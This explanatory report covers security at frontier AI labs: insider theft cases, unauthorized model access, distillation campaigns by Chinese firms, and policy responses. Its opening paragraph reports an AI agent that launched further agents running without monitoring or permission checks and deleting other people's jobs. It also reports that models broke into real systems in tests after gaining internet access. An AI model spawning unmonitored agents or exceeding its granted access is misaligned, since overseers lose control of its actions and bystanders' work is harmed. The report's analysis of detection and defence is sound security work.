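The Risk Report also describes a gap in monitoring. An employee whose AI use wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, which also ran without monitoring or the usual permission checks. Anthropic noticed because the agents accidentally deleted other people's jobs, a mistake a thief would take care to avoid. When the company published the report, its monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all activity on such clusters.

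According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had gained improper access to one of its strongest models, although they took no weights.

Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for signs of theft or sabotage. It also plans ambitious research projects on defence against the world's best-resourced attackers. Its policy calls for both by the time its models reach its threshold for automated AI research. According to thezvi, the August report describes only marginal progress. Complete logs could help the company find out what someone copied, even if it failed to stop them.

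### The other labs

The reported ratings cover only Anthropic and OpenAI. In August 2025 Google said its precautions for a new Gemini model were in line with RAND's level 2, which doesn't cover insiders. Google may have improved them since. Much less is known about Meta and xAI. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, so those weights don't need guarding, but its unreleased models and research still do. According to thezvi, Elon Musk has said that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety, but that doesn't rule out a strong security team.

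Security at these labs also matters, because a Chinese agency could target one of them if it found Anthropic and OpenAI too well protected.

Outsiders know even less about the security of Chinese labs. These labs publish many of their weights, but their unreleased models and training data are worth stealing too. RAND notes that it is much harder for a lab to secure its weights if its own country's intelligence services operate against organisations at home. A Chinese lab probably couldn't keep a valuable model from the Chinese government. Weak Chinese security would also make a theft from an American lab more dangerous, since other governments or criminals could then steal the Chinese copy, which even level 5 security at the American lab wouldn't protect.

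### Why exposure is not proof of theft

A lab at level 3 is exposed to theft by state agencies, but that doesn't mean any of them has stolen from it. Ynet notes that the Financial Times story contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen a model from either company.

The lack of a known theft is only weak reassurance. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 50 percent chance that a state tried to steal a lab's weights this year and a 60 percent chance that an attempt would succeed. The chance of a theft is then 30 percent. If victims discover and disclose half of such thefts, the chance is still about 18 percent after a year with no announcement. The assumed half is close to the estimate from Dean's workshop, which put the chance that the US government would learn of a theft of weights within a month at 47 percent.

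Beijing might also have good reasons not to attack yet. If Lohn is right that China's incentives are mixed, the chance of an attempted theft may be well below 50 percent. Beijing might also wait for a better model, as it does in *AI 2027*. A lab could therefore remain exposed for years and lose nothing until it built a model that a rival wanted enough to steal.

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

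RAND classifies attackers by the people, time and money they can commit, and AI lets them do more with the same resources. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which attackers used Claude. It concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded state operations and individuals. If AI agents can do 90% of the work of a team of ten professionals, one person can run an operation that used to need a crime syndicate. A lab at level 2 could then be vulnerable to people it could previously stop, even though its rating had not changed.

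Anthropic saw only the attackers it caught using its models, so these cases can't show how common such attacks are. It found no malicious activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards. But those models can clearly break into real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models did so in tests without the safeguards, after a misconfiguration gave them internet access.

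AI probably makes less difference to a state agency that already has 100 specialists. It could run more operations at once, but AI can't replace the agency's legal cover or its power to threaten an employee's family. For the same reason, AI does little to protect a lab from its own people, except by finding suspicious behaviour in records that no human has time to read.

The labs have an important advantage because they can use their best models to find and repair flaws in their own software while outsiders still have weaker tools. If Chinese models are three to nine months behind, a lab has roughly that long to fix the flaws its newest model can detect, and a lab that takes a year gets little benefit.

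AI agents also create new risks inside the lab. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal assistant with broad access to a company's code could reveal one team's secrets to another, which would defeat the purpose of compartmentalizing the work. As a lab hands more research over to agents, more of them need access to its most valuable work, and the lab has to monitor each one as it would an employee.

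A successful theft would take away the defenders' head start, because the thief could look for flaws in the lab's systems with the same model the defenders use to repair them.

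## Known breaches, leaks and insider thefts at AI companies

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case had emerged by early December 2026.

People have leaked weights, but only after the developer had shared them. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers posted one of the French lab's older models online. These leaks became known because the leakers published the files, which a spy would have no reason to do.

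AI companies have also lost chip designs, internal discussions, source code and control over who could use an unreleased model. Of the four main cases, only the one at Google has a known connection to China.

### The engineer who copied Google's files

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software that helps its chips run AI programs efficiently. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He first converted the files to another format, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

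In June 2022, the Chinese start-up Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He spent the following winter in China, where he helped Rongshu raise money. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan, which planned to build software for training large models on clusters of chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential* reports that the engineer stole more than 2,000 pages describing Google's own AI chips, its systems built on other companies' chips, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case did not include model weights.

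Google took precautions against theft. It logged employees' file transfers, restricted sensitive files to people who needed them, and compared login locations with badge records. It also limited network access for employees who travelled to China. While Ding was there, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to make him appear to be at work.

On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files to a second account, and Google noticed within six days. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the 500 earlier files. Google found those only on 29 December, after it learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing five weeks earlier as chief executive of Zhisuan, and then checked his past network activity. Google had apparently received a tip, according to The Wire China.

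Google therefore discovered the main theft about 19 months after it began and almost eight months after the last of those uploads. Its logs had recorded the uploads, but nobody had a reason to look for them. Ding had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

### What the courts decided about Ding

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

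Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023, and wrote that he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. But he had copied the files between May 2022 and April 2023, and the judge found too little evidence that he intended this at the time. The Justice Department has appealed, so the courts have not finally settled whether Ding stole the files for a state or only for his own ventures.

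The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to about a year in prison, a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". In the August ruling he had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The descriptions can both be fair, because someone can steal persistently for a year without a workable plan for using the material.

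A Zhisuan document that Ding circulated in November 2023 claimed that the company only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. His lawyers argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). They also say Zhisuan is defunct.

Nothing in the public record suggests that a leading Chinese lab gained even a month from the theft. The chip designs would have been hard to use without an advanced factory. The software for running large clusters could have been more useful, since any lab with thousands of chips has to make them work together. The case is good evidence that an employee can steal from a well-monitored company for a long time, but it is little help in estimating how much of a lead such a theft can remove.

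In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related firms. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026) reports that MiraclePlus denies ever investing in Zhisuan. According to the indictment, Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 that promised a MiraclePlus affiliate 7 percent of Zhisuan in return for capital. Both accounts could be true if the capital was never paid.

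### The hacker in OpenAI's forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest work, and copied details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff about the breach in April 2023, but the public did not learn of it until The New York Times reported it in July 2024.

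According to the newspaper, the executives kept the breach private because nobody had stolen information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Aschenbrenner, who was still at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and others from stealing its secrets.

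An outsider might find algorithmic insights in a forum like this. The value of the theft depends on how much detail the employees had written down and whether the hacker passed it on. If the executives were right that the hacker was a private individual, the theft probably did not affect the American lead, even though the hacker was able to read material that a foreign intelligence service would want.

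### The leak of Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program that runs on a customer's computer and sends work to a Claude model on a server. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed all of the program's source code. The leak did not include the model's weights.

The leaked code revealed one of Anthropic's defences, which Lohn describes as a routine for poisoning models that try to copy the product. Lohn assumes that Chinese readers noticed the routine, and rivals that know about it can avoid it. Rivals could also study how Anthropic gets a model to plan, use tools and correct its mistakes, though American competitors could do this as easily as Chinese ones.

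### Outsiders using Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company let only selected organisations use it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got access the same day. The Next Web reported that the forum's members collect information about unreleased models and found this one by guessing its web address. One of them worked for an outside contractor, according to Fortune (2026).

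The group used Mythos regularly. According to Tom's Hardware, it avoided questions about cybersecurity and asked the model for simple things such as websites so that Anthropic would not notice. It then gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

Anthropic's August Risk Report described a breach by contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an access key, which let them reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, cut off the access within 90 minutes and repaired the flaw the same day. Nobody took weights or customer data.

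The two accounts probably describe the same incident, since the month and length of access match and both involve a vendor. They differ on how the group got in, but it could have both guessed an address and obtained a key during the same break-in.

Using a model is much less valuable to a rival than having its weights. Once Anthropic cut off access, the group kept only the answers it had saved. But two weeks of access would be long enough for an intelligence service to learn what Mythos can do and search for flaws in software that its targets use.

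*Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, asks why anyone should assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian agencies did not have access too. If hobbyists could get in, a state agency surely could have, but that doesn't mean one did. An agency might have preferred not to risk a better source by using such an easily discovered route. But Anthropic would have found a quiet intruder harder to catch than a group that gave demonstrations to a journalist.

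### Vendors as a way in

According to Tom's Hardware, the group knew how Anthropic named its models partly because of an earlier hack of Mercor, a company that recruits people to judge and improve AI answers. The breach at one company helped outsiders get into another. Mercor has worked for several leading labs, and a thief who breaks into a vendor like this might learn something about each of them, such as which skills they are teaching their models and how they grade the results.

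Labs also give many outsiders access to their models. About 50,000 people worked on Anthropic's feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has since written that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors before April 2026.

During those eleven months, a misused setting switched off both the filters against biological weapons on these platforms and the record of what the filters would have caught. When Anthropic discovered this, it used a model to search the stored conversations for suspicious ones. Staff read the 62 that had not come from Anthropic's own teams or from authorised tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

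This was a failure of safeguards rather than a theft, but it shows that a company can be unaware of a weakness in its defences for almost a year. Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered problems of this kind were now more likely.

### What state hackers have done elsewhere

There is no public evidence that state hackers have stolen from a frontier lab, but Chinese state hackers have broken into many other well-defended targets. Lohn's examples include the theft of US government personnel records, the theft of the credit company Equifax's data on about half of all Americans, and the Volt Typhoon intrusions into critical infrastructure.

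In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's e-mail service and read messages at the State and Commerce departments. The State Department kept unusually detailed logs, so it noticed the breach after about a month, before Microsoft did. AI labs rent much of their computing from large cloud companies, so they rely partly on those companies' security. Anthropic warns that its exposure grows as it adds computing from providers whose defences vary in quality.

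These cases are evidence of what attackers can do, though a mailbox is easier to copy than model weights on a restricted server. An agency that could steal a model may also have had more pressing targets. Lohn thinks China had only limited reasons to steal AI until recently.

According to CNN, Google's security researchers reported in September 2026 that hackers were increasingly targeting AI models and source code for espionage, extortion and free computing power. Anthropic expects that blocking distillation through fraudulent accounts will make stealing model weights more attractive by comparison.

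### How long the companies took to notice

| Case | Who was responsible | Time before the company noticed | What alerted it | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI files | An employee with Chinese ventures | 19 months from the first upload | Apparently a tip, then its own logs | March 2024 |
| OpenAI's forum | A hacker, believed to be a private individual | At most a few months | Not disclosed | July 2024 |
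| Claude Code's source | Anthropic, by accident | Very little | The code was public | March 2026 |
| Mythos Preview | Contractors and other outsiders | About two weeks | An outside tip | April 2026 |

Nineteen months is about twice the nine-month lead in the earlier examples. If Ding had passed a lab's training methods to a capable rival as he copied them, the rival could have closed that lead before Google discovered the theft.

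The cases are too few and too different to average. The public also knows about them only because the company discovered them and someone then disclosed them. OpenAI discovered its breach within a few months, but the breach took more than a year to become public.

Known cases also make detection look faster than it is, because the thefts that take longest to discover are still unknown. Suppose thieves had struck labs at a steady rate for the past two years, and labs took three years on average to discover a theft, with the same chance of discovery every month. By now the labs would have found only 27 percent of the thefts. They would have taken about seven months on average to find those, so anyone looking only at known cases would think labs discovered thefts five times as fast as they did.

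The known culprits also behaved in ways that a careful spy would not. Ding pitched his company on a stage in Beijing while he still worked for Google, and the Mythos group invited a reporter to watch. An intelligence service that stole a model would try to leave no such clues. We can therefore learn very little from the record about thefts by states, because it would look the same whether there had been none or several.

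### What could reveal the hidden thefts

A lab could estimate how many employees are stealing by auditing a random sample of them. If investigators examine the past file transfers of n employees and find no thief, they can be 95 percent confident that the true share of thieves is below about 3/n. To rule out Dean's assumed leaker rate of 0.5 percent, they would have to examine about 600 people. Many research teams are smaller than that, so several labs would need to pool their results.

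Such an audit can detect only logged activity. It would have shown Ding's uploads, but not a researcher describing a training method over dinner. The lab also has to keep its logs long enough. Google could reconstruct uploads from 19 months earlier, but not if it had deleted its records after a year.

A lab could stage thefts to measure how well it detects real ones. If trusted testers tried to remove harmless files 20 times and the security team caught 12 attempts, its detection rate would be 60 percent. If the lab also discovered three real thefts in the same period, it could estimate that about five had occurred. That estimate would be too low if the real thieves were better at avoiding detection than the testers, as the best state hackers probably would be.

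Anthropic has tested the system that monitors its own AI agents. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, according to rud.is. Anthropic has fixed some of them. Outsiders would find it hard to judge how secure the company's model weights are. Anthropic lists ten protections, including limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access, but it has redacted its caveats on six of them.

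A developer can also mark material it expects to lose so that leaks can be traced. Mistral's chief executive said that the copy of its model that leaked in 2024 carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the source. A lab could also put a different false detail in each team's copy of a research document and watch for those details elsewhere. Marking works only if the thief publishes or sells the material, or if an intelligence agency sees it inside the thief's network.

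The best evidence of theft would come from the thief's side, as it did when the Stasi's database survived. American intelligence agencies may already have some. But if an agency learns that a Chinese lab has a stolen American model, it may be reluctant to warn the victim, because the victim's response could expose the agency's source.

Lohn suggests that the US cybersecurity agency CISA might require AI developers to report breaches. California and New York already have laws that call for incident reports, but he considers their requirements generic. A federal rule could have alerted officials to OpenAI's breach in 2023. It would not have shortened the 19 months before Google found Ding's files, because Google couldn't report a theft it hadn't noticed.

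## Copying models through their answers: the distillation campaigns

A company can distil Claude without breaking into Anthropic, because it trains on answers that Anthropic's servers send it. Anthropic has attributed more than 200 million exchanges with Claude to Chinese companies. In September 2026, three American agencies called distillation the core of how such companies develop AI.

### From question to trained model

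In distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the model in training is the student. The developer writes questions in a field where the student is weak, sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. It then trains the student to predict each remaining answer word by word. At every word, the training program looks up the probability p that the student gave to the word the teacher actually wrote, and imposes a penalty of

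−ln(p)

If p is 20 percent, the penalty is 1.6. The program then adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, which falls to 0.2 by the time p reaches 80 percent. After many millions of these adjustments, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, even in reply to new questions of the same kind.

The most valuable answers include a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before it answers. The answer to a maths problem may give the student only one number to imitate, while a 2,000-word trace shows which method the teacher chose, where it went wrong and how it found the mistake. What the student learns from the trace carries over to other problems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions experiments in which distilled models could help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the training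 exchanges contained little about either subject. American labs therefore hide the full traces or show only summaries, and many of the campaigns have tried to get around this.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes other uses for a teacher model. The teacher can write practice problems, clean up training data and grade the student's own attempts. Grading goes beyond imitation because it lets the student learn from solutions the teacher never wrote.

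Imitation also reduces the computing needed for training by trial and reward. A student model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts needs, on average, 1,000 attempts for each success it can learn from. If imitating the teacher first raises its success rate to one in 20, it needs only 20. This reduction matters a lot to a lab that is short of chips, and the teacher's share of the work runs on the American company's chips.

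Distillation is also an ordinary commercial technique. Toner gives the example of Gemini Flash, the fast, cheap models that Google distils from its larger ones. OpenAI offers tools that let business customers distil its models, and academics distil commercial models for research. Anthropic objects to companies that distil models covertly, on a large scale and without permission. It does not sell Claude in China, so the companies it accuses reached the model through resellers and accounts with false identities, some of them paid for with stolen cards.

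### Anthropic's count

In February 2026, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of them and DeepSeek for less than 1 percent. The September report added four companies and much larger numbers:

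| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | – |
| Zhipu | none | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
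| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

The seventh company, SenseTime, had bought saved conversations with Claude from data vendors.

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. To switch that quickly, MiniMax must have been watching Anthropic's releases closely and using a pipeline that works with any teacher model.

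The Alibaba campaign was the largest Anthropic has measured. At its peak, it involved nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, and it focused on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train three versions of its Qwen model. When Anthropic banned one large group of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's published plans. Outsiders can't check any of this without the logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But it has made specific claims about named firms, some of which do business abroad, and inventing those claims would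 be a considerable risk.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much of Claude's output went into training. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Alibaba's engineers also used Claude to help build research software. Some of the exchanges therefore served customers or staff, and nobody outside the companies knows how many were used for training.

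### What Washington has alleged

OpenAI wrote to a House committee in February that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini but did not name a company.

The White House took up the accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. The memorandum named no companies (Defense One, 2026). Kratsios wrote that the administration would share information with American labs, develop defences with them and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. In July he accused Moonshot by name of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*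 (Johnson, 2026).

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory about six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which is Zhipu's name outside China. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies list the American models each company queried and the skills it was after. StepFun, for example, used several Claude and GPT-5 models to improve the coding of its Step 4 model, and Z.AI took billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

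According to CNN, the agencies concluded from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of how these companies develop their models, and more than an addition to their own work. The scale and sophistication are good evidence that the companies badly wanted the answers, but they don't show how much the companies' models improved.

The advisory says that DeepSeek's campaign fed the training of V3 and R1, and lists Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models DeepSeek queried. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those three models came out, so they could have contributed only to later updates. Some of the older GPT-4 models on the list could have helped train the original versions. The timing matters for the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost is misleading because it leaves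 out the cost of distilled data.

The advisory also repeats the claim that Moonshot used Fable to train K3. According to Anthropic's report, published the same month, Moonshot's traffic went mostly to Opus. The only attempt on Fable that the report describes was by Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards. The government may have had other evidence, such as intelligence or records from resellers.

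The agencies are cautious about Beijing's role. They say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed them. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state coordination in the advisory.

### The Chinese replies

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April memorandum "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, said that the United States was hyping "so-called 'distillation'" to deliberately attack the progress of China's AI industry, and that China firmly rejected this. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry said the next day that Chinese AI had developed through self-reliance and strength in science and technology. She told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations and said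 that the two countries, as major AI powers, should cooperate more.

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment on the advisory. Moonshot had already told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, the arrangement of the model's internal parts, and not from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Zhipu also said that a new design let GLM-5.4, the 750-billion-parameter model it released in November, match models three or four times as large.

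The embassy and the ministry rejected the accusation as a whole, without discussing particular accounts or dates. Moonshot's denial is more useful because it offers another explanation, and outsiders can test part of it. K3's weights and technical report are public, so researchers can build small models with and without the new architecture and compare them. They can't recover the training data from the weights, though, and K3 could owe its progress to both a better architecture and distilled data.

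### How much the answers can teach

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI put the worked examples DeepSeek used to train R1 at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS argues that the February total was larger by orders of magnitude, even when divided among the three companies.

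The companies' shares were very unequal, though an equal division would give each company 8 to 21 times R1's examples. Lambert's estimate implies roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 set. MiniMax's 13 million would come to at least 120 billion. On the February evidence, MiniMax had enough material to shape a whole stage of training, while DeepSeek had enough for a useful supplement. In two weeks of July, however, DeepSeek made 12.1 million exchanges, close to MiniMax's total.

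DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 contains one of the clearest measurements of what a given number of examples can do. DeepSeek trained an open Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples that it had produced with its own models. The student then solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a difficult American maths competition, against 79.8 percent for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same model by trial and reward, the model reached only 47 percent. So fewer than a million good examples can give a small model most of its teacher's ability in a field where answers are easy to check. The experiment doesn't show what 100 million exchanges would add to a model that is already near the frontier, in work such as running a long software project. Later examples usually add less, because they increasingly repeat what the student already knows.

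Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but its report includes no figures. Epoch AI found that distillation meaningfully improved publicly available models on specific benchmarks.

The decisive test of how much distillation helped a Chinese model would be to train the model twice, with and without the distilled data. Nobody outside the Chinese labs can do this, and CNAS estimates that the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars even if the lab handed over everything needed. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models do relatively well on coding and science tests and worse on abstract puzzles. Their developers may have copied the skills that are easiest to copy, but the same pattern would appear if they had put their limited resources into the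 skills that customers pay for.

CNAS therefore relies partly on the companies' behaviour, and argues that such campaigns would be a "remarkable strategic error" if they weren't worthwhile. It also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". The companies' behaviour suggests that distillation is worth more than it costs, but the benefit could still be fairly modest, since resellers offer access at a fraction of the official price.

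### What the labs did for themselves

DeepSeek's technical reports contain substantial research of its own. It developed a form of attention that needs much less memory for V2, the predecessor of V3. V3 uses the same method, and DeepSeek trained it with lower-precision numbers than was usual for a model that large, which saves computing time. The R1 report describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason without worked solutions to imitate. DeepSeek gave it problems and rewarded correct answers, and its score on the same maths competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

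If that account is accurate, DeepSeek could produce strong reasoning without copying anyone's traces. Distillation could still have played a part, because R1-Zero began as a version of V3, whose training data could have included text written by American models, collected deliberately or picked up from the web. But "critical core" is hard to reconcile with R1-Zero unless V3 already had most of the ability.

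If Chinese labs depend on distillation, they should slow down when American labs block it, and American countermeasures provided a rough test of this in the autumn of 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that Zhipu had missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation. Zhipu had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, until a new American rule on overseas data centres threatened to push the release into 2027.

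According to that account, which comes from a single anonymous source, the safeguards delayed one Zhipu model by about a month, and the loss of computing power could delay the company longer. The two restrictions came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. People close to Moonshot were more worried about chips. They expected the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if the company lost all its overseas computing.

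Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, the later stage in which a lab refines a model for particular tasks, and so delays the smaller updates between flagship models. Limits on computing power affect pre-training, which builds a flagship's basic abilities. Chan's account fits the evidence better than the agencies' wording. Distillation appears to be important to post-training at several Chinese labs, but the public record doesn't show that it is the main source of any lab's ability. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours action against the companies, also says the record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any of them.

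### Whether it is against the law

American law doesn't clearly prohibit distillation. Lohn testified in April that it was unclear whether the practice violated the main computer-crime law, the law on digital copyright or the law against economic espionage. A trade-secret case would raise the new question of whether answers a company sells to the public can be secrets.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* says the computer-crime law fits better, because the companies allegedly used fraudulent accounts to get past access restrictions. But prosecutors would be unlikely to bring defendants from China to an American court.

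The American labs are also open to a charge of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing and pictures, often without permission. Authors, artists and publishers are suing them for it. A critic can fairly ask why training on a novelist's book is acceptable if training on Claude's answers is theft. The strongest reply is that using stolen cards and false identities to gain access is wrong whatever the courts decide about training, but that doesn't cover a company that buys transcripts from a reseller's honest customers.

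### The bill and the threatened sanctions

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced in the House on 15 April 2026, would resolve part of this uncertainty. It would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that had extracted capabilities from American models, and create a public list of them. A committee of officials would then vote on whether to add each company to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. The president could also freeze a company's American assets.

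The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

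MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that a milder bill from October would direct NIST, a federal standards agency, to define distillation attacks and publish voluntary guidance. The bill went to a House committee.

The administration doesn't need a new law to impose sanctions. After the September advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In November the administration did list a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, because of the risk that the subsidiary would divert restricted chips. Alibaba told the Global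 Times that the subsidiary had never done so and that it would fight the decision. By early December the administration had not announced any listings for distillation.

Putting a company on the Entity List might not stop it from distilling. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 for its links to the Chinese military, and Anthropic still counted more than 3 million exchanges from it in the summer of 2026. Freezing a company's assets would hurt it more, but would also cause trouble for the many American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Beijing could retaliate by restricting rare earths, metals that much American industry depends on and that the United States has little capacity to refine.

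### What a provider can see

Distillation is much easier to notice than most thefts of weights or code, because every question passes through the provider's systems. Campaigns also follow a recognisable pattern, in which many accounts send large numbers of very similar questions about the skills most useful for training.

No single provider sees all of it, however, because a company can spread its questions over several American models and cloud services. Amazon promises customers who use Claude through its cloud that it won't share their questions or the answers with Anthropic. Just Security reports that rival labs share little information about distillation because they aren't sure what antitrust law allows. When a lab buys saved conversations from a reseller, there may be no campaign to detect, since real users asked the questions for their own purposes.

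The agencies' advisory suggests that providers should secretly give suspected distillers worse answers, so that the distillers don't realise they need another way to get access. But distillers are rare among customers, so even a fairly accurate detector could flag more ordinary customers than distillers. Suppose 100 of a provider's 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The provider would give worse answers to 90 distillers and 999 ordinary customers, none of whom would know.

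Even with perfect detection, a provider would know only what it had sent. Anthropic followed MiniMax's campaign from the first stages of data collection to the release of the finished model. To measure how much its 13 million answers had contributed, Anthropic would have had to compare that model with the one MiniMax would have built without them.

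## Whether the measured US–China gap shows the effect of theft

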